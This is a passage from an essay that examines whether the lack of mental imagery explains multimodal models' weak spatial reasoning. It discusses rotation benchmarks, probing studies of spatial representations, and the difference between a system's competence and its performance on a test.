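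In the example they print, the car park is 10 units wide and 10 high. The red car is 0.90 wide, and its centre is at $x = 4.51$. It has to drive straight down to the exit, so it needs everything between $x = 4.06$ and $x = 4.96$ to be clear. Car C is 2.00 long and 0.90 wide, has its centre at (4.51, 2.57), and is tilted by 30 degrees. Half of its horizontal extent is

$$1.00 \cos 30^\circ + 0.45 \sin 30^\circ \approx 1.09,$$

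so it covers the space from $x = 3.42$ to $x = 5.60$ and blocks the way. If it drives forward, it slides down and to the right until it touches the bottom wall. Its centre is then at about $x = 7.4$ and its left edge at about 6.3, which leaves the path clear. Another car is also in the way, and the solver has to check it in the same manner.

Zeller and colleagues point out that a person would find this much more tiresome than looking at the picture. The comparison with people is also rough, because the five students worked from pictures under time pressure, while the models had exact measurements and no time limit. But both models did much worse with pictures than with numbers on the same puzzles. They could plan the moves and work out the collisions in text, but they could not reliably get the necessary geometry from the picture.

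### When transcription becomes too expensive

Rush Hour is easier to transcribe than many visual problems because every car is a rectangle, and five numbers describe a rectangle's position, size and angle exactly. An irregular jigsaw piece might need dozens of points, and points can only approximate a curved outline. The solver also has to do more with the points, such as checking whether two outlines fit together without a gap.

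The sliding puzzle from the same benchmark is harder to describe in text, because solving it depends on which edges of the photograph's tiles match, and no short list of measurements captures that for photographs in general. Writing down every pixel of a 512 by 512 photograph would take 786,432 numbers, and the solver would still have to find the matching edges among them. A caption such as "the top of a dog's ear" may be enough for some tiles, but it would not distinguish two patches of grass.

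Transcribing a problem into text also requires someone to decide which details matter before solving it. The list for Rush Hour leaves out the colour of every car except the red one because the rules make the other colours irrelevant. With an unfamiliar machine or a cluttered room, people may not know in advance which details to include, while a picture keeps many of them available.

A model that starts from a picture must also write the transcription itself. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) measured how well Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini could transcribe pictures of a grid whose filled cells were marked with either text characters or filled squares. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the filled cells and reports few false ones. Claude and ChatGPT scored about 84% with characters, but all three models scored between 29% and 39% with squares.

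The layout was the same in both versions, so the grid was not too complicated for the models to write down. They read characters well but had trouble locating plain shapes. The study suggests that they rely on something like text recognition when they need precise positions. A model's ability to reason about coordinates is therefore of little use until it is given them.

### Describing a rotation step by step

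Rotation in three dimensions is harder to describe than folding or sliding, but it also follows simple rules. Let $x$ point right, $y$ away from the viewer and $z$ up. A quarter turn to the left, seen from above, moves $(x, y, z)$ to $(-y, x, z)$, so a notch facing right ends up facing away. Tipping the object a quarter turn towards the viewer then moves $(x, y, z)$ to $(x, -z, y)$, and the notch faces up.

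*Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence* tested whether GPT-5.6 could reason like this from pictures, using the 30 problems of the Revised Purdue Spatial Visualization Test. Each problem shows an object before and after a rotation. The test-taker then chooses which of five pictures shows a second object after the same rotation, so guessing would give 20%.

The researchers gave the model a fixed series of steps. It first described a distinctive feature of the first object, such as a notch on the right face, and where the rotation had moved that feature. It then applied the same rotation to the second object in words, predicted where that object's features would end up, and checked each option against the prediction. One variant added five worked examples, and another let the model try further strategies when it was unsure. The researchers also repeated the test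 with labelled $x$, $y$ and $z$ axes drawn on the pictures.

| Instructions | Original pictures | Pictures with axes |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the test question | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Structured steps | 40.0% | 100% |
| Structured steps and worked examples | 48.0% | 96.0% |
| Structured steps and further strategies | 43.3% | 96.7% |

Words alone helped, but on the original pictures GPT-5.6 still scored well below the 63.6% that 1,022 undergraduates had averaged in an earlier study. The axes did little by themselves, but combined with the steps they nearly eliminated the mistakes. Results did not differ significantly among the three sets of instructions.

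The researchers see this as support for dual-coding theory, because the model did best with both visual and verbal information. A simpler explanation is that the axes turned a visual problem into a verbal one. Following the checklist means checking whether the axes in each option point in the predicted directions, so the model may have been able to answer largely by reading the labels, without working out the objects' shapes. The coordinate grids that helped models solve mazes probably worked much the same way.

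The test has only 30 problems, and the answers are on the internet. When the researchers told the model to search for them, it found them and scored 100%. In the main experiments they told it not to search, and they judged from its written reasoning that it had not. GPT-5.6 may also have seen the problems in training, but if it had relied on memory, it should have done well on the original pictures too.

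### What models learn about the world from text

All of these tests concern how a model reasons once it has the relevant facts, which is a separate question from whether text can teach it those facts. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied the second question in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 English words, as thousands of people had done. Some ratings concerned general or emotional qualities, such as how exciting a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. Others concerned actions with parts of the body or the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it.

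GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. For each kind of rating, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for general and emotional ratings, 4 of 24 for sensory ratings, and 2 of 20 for motor ratings. Those six sensory and motor results all came from GPT-4, so the text-only models showed lower agreement on every sensory and motor rating.

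The models with visual training also improved more on ratings that are more closely related to vision. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's lead over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, which suggests that what a model learns from pictures can carry over to another sense.

This is some of the better evidence for the knowledge reading, but it has several weaknesses. The models date from 2023, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to pictures. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model that takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may have closed some of the gap. The ratings also didn't require a model to work out where something is or how it would look after a turn. A model could misjudge how much people use their arms when they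 think of a flower and still work out how the flower would look when turned.

*Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) comes closer to spatial reasoning. It compared four VLMs with text-only models from the same families on problems about grids, all given as text. Visual training had no consistent effect on navigation problems. The VLM did better in one family and worse in another, and the two Llama models were about equal. But all four VLMs did better than their text-only counterparts at composing structures from coordinates. Learning from pictures may therefore help more with arranging shapes than with finding a route. VLMs learn to describe pictures, not to predict them, so even this benefit would not require the kind of training that the knowledge reading refers to.

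## How much the comparison with human cognition can support

Wu and colleagues explain why models reason poorly about space by analogy with people. The analogy supports their explanation only if "verbal" means roughly the same thing for people and models, the human evidence shows what imagery contributes, and similar failures indicate similar causes.

### What "verbal" means in a model

Paivio used "verbal code" to mean inner speech in a natural language such as English. A model's written chain of thought resembles inner speech because it is also a sequence of words. But the model computes each word from internal vectors, which are not sentences in any language and, in a vision-language model, come partly from pixels.

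Calling the vectors verbal because the model learned them largely from text raises a problem that also affects some versions of Paivio's theory. Some psychologists replaced inner speech in the theory with mentalese, the hypothetical language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this pairs things from different levels. People experience inner speech and images, whereas theorists only infer that mentalese exists, and many of them think that images depend on it too. Similarly, BAGEL computes both its words and its pictures from vectors. It is also unclear whether Paivio's evidence would carry over, since his experiments compared words with images, not with a format underneath both.

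Some researchers have looked for spatial structure in the vectors directly. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes linear probes of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as it processed 10,000 sentences like "the watch is to the right of the radio". Beyond the earliest layers, the probes reliably classified the relation as above, below, left or right. But each sentence names the relation, so a probe might succeed just by detecting the word "right".

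Changing the vectors is a better test. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) does this with VLMs and natural images. The researchers identified a part of an object's vector that depends on where the object is, which they call a spatial ID. In the photograph of the breakfast table, for example, the vector for the word "cup" would include the ID for the cup's place in the picture. If $x$ is that vector, they subtract the ID for the old place and add the ID for a new one:

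$$\tilde{x} = x - \Delta_{\text{old}} + \Delta_{\text{new}}.$$

The rest of the model then runs as usual. The researchers conclude that spatial IDs affect the model's answers about location, even when the photograph stays the same. The closer they moved one object's ID to a position between two other objects, the more likely the model was to answer that the object was "in between" them. This graded effect is harder to explain as a stored word, and it counts against describing a VLM's internal reasoning as purely verbal.

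An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, found much less structure in two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They gave the models three kinds of text problem: combining relations such as "A is left of B", working out the result of rotations and changes of viewpoint, and following a list of moves to a final position. They scored linear probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that a probe predicts, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On English problems, the best scores for the instruction-trained Qwen model were 0.37 for relative position, 0.40 for final position and about 0 for orientation.

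Interventions showed that the spatial information could influence the models' answers, but An and colleagues describe it as "transient" and "fragmented" because it faded in the last layers and differed between kinds of problem. The fading may not mean much, since Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they probed BAGEL on mazes, and suggest that the last layers specialise in predicting the next word. An and colleagues also made the models answer immediately with a single token, so their results may understate what the models can represent when they reason step by step.

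An imagery code contains more than a precise record of location. In Kosslyn's account, a mental image of a cup also shows the cup's shape and which way the handle points, while a spatial ID gives only its position. People can also rotate a mental image and inspect the result, and the near-zero scores for orientation provide no evidence that these small models have a representation they could rotate.

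Spatial imagery is probably the nearest human counterpart to a spatial ID, and Phillips thinks most people with aphantasia still have it. Luo and colleagues consider the notion of spatial imagery underspecified. They doubt that anyone can settle whether the spatial representations of people with aphantasia count as imagery, and they argue that the answer matters little for building machines that reason about space. The same applies to whether a model's vectors count as imagery. Asking which transformations a representation supports is more useful than assigning it to one of Paivio's codes.

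### A citation about algebra

Besides Monzel and Reuter's search experiment, Wu and colleagues give one piece of human evidence that imagery is useful. They write that it has advantages over words "in memory encoding and retrieval", and cite Landy and Goldstone's *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?* (2007), which reports four experiments on algebra. None of them tests memory for images or compares images with words.

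Landy and Goldstone asked students whether equations were true for all values of the letters. One such equation is

$$a + b \times c + d = c + d \times a + b.$$

With $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=3$ and $d=4$, the left side is $1+6+4=11$ and the right side is $3+4+2=9$, so the equation is not valid. Someone who wrongly added before multiplying would get 21 on both sides ($3 \times 7$ and $7 \times 3$) and would accept it. With other equations, the wrong order of operations still led to the correct answer.

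In the first experiment, the researchers put narrow gaps around the multiplication signs in some equations, which fits the correct order of operations, and around the plus signs in others, which makes the additions look like units. When the order mattered, the 44 students whose results they analysed were 38.7 percentage points more accurate with the helpful spacing than with the misleading spacing, and all but one did better with it. The difference was only 2 points when the order did not matter. The students were told after every answer whether they were right, yet spacing still made a difference of 14 points at the end.

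The other experiments encouraged the same mistake by putting ovals around terms, by giving neighbouring terms a similar form, or by using neighbouring letters of the alphabet. The last two methods had smaller effects. *A perceptual account of symbolic reasoning*, a later discussion of this research, again uses the experiments as evidence that visual structure influences algebra. The students did not need to form or remember an image, because each equation stayed on the screen until they answered. Landy and Goldstone mention mental images only in passing, as something a person might inspect instead of the written equation.

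The citation therefore does not support Wu and colleagues' sentence, although much of the research on memory for pictures and concrete words does. The algebra results are also awkward for the rest of their argument, which treats mathematics as a verbal domain. Landy and Goldstone conclude that formal reasoning "is more visual than is usually proposed". If people use visual processes in algebra, and models are excellent at algebra in text, people's use of visual processes for a task does not show that a machine needs them. The experiments do not show that people need them either, since the visual grouping often misled participants.

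### From similar failures to a similar cause

Multimodal models' spatial failures don't closely resemble those of people with aphantasia, who are slower than other people on some tasks but about as accurate at mental rotation. Models often get rotation wrong. Even similar behaviour can have different causes. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of an expression that looks like a smile, which probably reflects happiness in a baby but signifies terror in a monkey.

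Bayes' rule shows how much a failure can tell us about its cause. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a model lacks imagery, $R$ a rival such as too little training on rotated objects, and $E$ the model's failure at rotation. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)}.$$

Suppose $H$ and $R$ are the only two explanations and start out equally likely, and that failure has a probability of 0.9 under $H$ and 0.8 under $R$. A failure then shifts the odds to only 9 to 8 in favor of $H$, raising its probability from 50% to about 53%. Hundreds more failures of the same kind might add very little, because they would probably have the same cause as the first.

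The psychologist Chaz Firestone raises a different problem in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), which distinguishes competence, what a system knows or can compute, from performance, what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Sometimes a difference remains in a fairer test. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, in case chimpanzees fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, but Nim never mastered its grammar.

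When comparing people and machines, Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment, an image-recognition network had called an abstract pattern a "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the network more often than chance would predict, so its odd answer came partly from the list of options. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, Kul and Wills (2026) placed similar constraints on people and recent models. The models could match or beat people under conditions that suited machines, but had trouble with some real-world categories unless the researchers adapted the models to the task.

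Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the same distinction to language models and describe three things that can hide a competence:

- **An extra demand.** In a study of complicated nested sentences, people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.
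- **Too little computation.** A model may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can write out its steps. GPT-5's scores at combining imagined letters, for example, rose with the amount of reasoning it did.
- **Interference.** A model may contain a method that works and another that gets in its way. The VLMs that favoured certain answer letters whatever the picture showed may be an example.

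An and colleagues seem to have found a clear case of a model holding spatial information that its answers do not show. On the English problems, Llama-3-8B correctly answered only 4% of the questions about relations and 2% of those about moves, far below what guessing should give. The instruction-trained Qwen model scored 49% and 62%. Yet the probes recovered positions about equally well from both models. Llama probably failed to give its answers in the required form. The probe results do not show that it could have solved the problems, because a model can hold information without using it. But we can learn almost nothing from its scores about how it represents space.

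Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a system is competent only if its method resembles the human one. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people do it differently, whereas one that has only memorised a table of sums cannot. By the same reasoning, a model that can rotate any object by calculating with coordinates is competent at rotation, whether or not it has anything like an image.

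An earlier case shows that a failure can suggest the wrong missing component. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but not whether two shapes were the same. He considered human limitations, answer options and other ways the comparison with people might be unfair, and judged the difference between people and the networks to be real. The networks passed information only forwards, from earlier layers to later ones, and the researchers who tested them attributed the failure to this design. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, examined visual reasoning tasks and concluded that feedback, which carries information from later layers to earlier ones, might not be necessary. They distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from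 one that is necessary. Similarly, imagery may be sufficient for people to solve a spatial problem without being necessary for a machine.

### In defence of the analogy

An analogy can suggest good hypotheses even if it is weak evidence for them. Firestone cites research in which networks handled distorted images better once they had a humanlike fovea, the small central part of the eye that sees sharply, or a layer that simulates early visual cortex. Budny and colleagues see promise in models that link each step of their written reasoning to a place in the picture, much as people look at one thing after another. Dual-coding theory has also encouraged researchers to build models that draw as they reason.

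Luo and colleagues, who defend the human mind as a reference point for design, point out that robots have become better at handling objects and making long plans when they use vision models that extract detailed features from images. This supports their view that perceptual detail is important, but it concerns what a robot can extract from its cameras and is little evidence about imagining something that is not there. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities. Following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they use these abilities as a guide to what to look for, without requiring a machine to match them.

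Wu and colleagues also tested a prediction that could have failed. Their visual superiority hypothesis implied that drawing would help with paper folding and stacks of cubes, and it did. The lack of benefit in mazes and Sokoban is less impressive as a prediction. They say they included the two puzzles because earlier researchers had often used them, and they explain why drawing didn't help only when they discuss the results.

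The successful predictions also support the visual superiority hypothesis more than they support the comparison with people. A reader of Larkin and Simon on diagrams could have predicted that a picture of half-folded paper would be more useful than a table of 128 entries, without a theory of how many codes the mind has.

### What would make the analogy evidence

The analogy would become evidence if models resembled people who lack imagery in ways that rival explanations do not predict, perhaps by showing the same error patterns. Budny and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between people's and models' accuracy across 37 geometric concepts, but they acknowledge that both may find the same concepts hard for different reasons. The patterns also differed in places. Giving overlapping shapes different colours helped models count them but did not significantly help people. McCarty and Morales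 likewise found that people and models made very different mistakes when combining imagined letters.

A stricter comparison would look at individual questions and correct for agreement by chance. Suppose a person gets 90% right and a model 60%. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 54% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree in this sense on 58%. If they actually agree on 70%, the corrected score is

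$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.29,$$

where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For Wu and colleagues' argument, the score should be higher between models and people with aphantasia than between models and everyone else. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Another sign would be effort that rises with the angle of rotation. Budny and colleagues found that people took longer to respond as the angle increased. For models, they measured accuracy instead, which fell sharply beyond 75 degrees. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it generates, so extra effort would have to appear as more written steps or more pictures. Zeller and colleagues counted tokens on puzzles of increasing difficulty and got mixed results, but those puzzles did not vary the angle of a single rotation.

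Even a clear relationship between effort and angle would be ambiguous evidence of visual imagery, since people with aphantasia, who have little or no visual imagery, also take longer at larger angles. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a neural model that compares Shepard and Metzler's shapes and partly reproduces human response times. The model typically needs only one turning action for a rotation of either 120 or 180 degrees, so it cannot directly explain why people take longer at 180. The researchers also found that people's times varied considerably at large angles, which casts doubt on the idea that people mentally rotate shapes at a constant speed.

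Recognising a rotated object is even weaker evidence. *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (2025) notes that studies of young children mostly measure how long they look at an object and its mirror image, and have found no linear relationship between looking time and angle. The children may be recognising the object without mentally rotating it, and a model that gives the right answer could be doing the same.

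Selectively damaging a model would be more informative. If the model has two codes, damaging one should impair its spatial answers but not its verbal ones, and damaging the other should do the reverse. Neurologists have found patients with opposite impairments of object and spatial imagery, and Firestone mentions the possibility of studying "lesions" in artificial networks. Experiments that change spatial IDs are a step in this direction, as are An and colleagues' interventions, but they show only that certain information affects spatial answers, not that the model has two separate codes. Aerni and colleagues' models could draw features they could not describe, which is half of the predicted pattern, but this resulted from training rather than damage.

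Disabling the weights that BAGEL uses to generate images would reveal little about whether it has an imagery code. BAGEL does not use those weights when it reasons only in text, so its text answers would stay the same either way. An informative test would have to disrupt spatial information in the part of the model that produces the text.

Researchers have tested only one criterion fairly directly, that gains are limited to the predicted tasks, in experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Budny and colleagues. But the two groups have different explanations. Budny and colleagues blame the lack of step-by-step looking. They predicted that written reasoning would help most with counting when a model could identify each shape by its colour, and that picture-editing software would help only when the model could isolate the objects. Both predictions held. With the software, o3 counted separate shapes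 perfectly when they were all the same colour.

Each explanation has therefore passed its own test, but neither test rules out the other explanation. The software that o3 used on those problems could both crop and rotate the pictures. Cropping lets a model examine one part at a time, while rotating gives it a changed picture that it would otherwise have to imagine. An experimenter could help separate the explanations by allowing only one operation at a time and seeing which accounts for the improvement.
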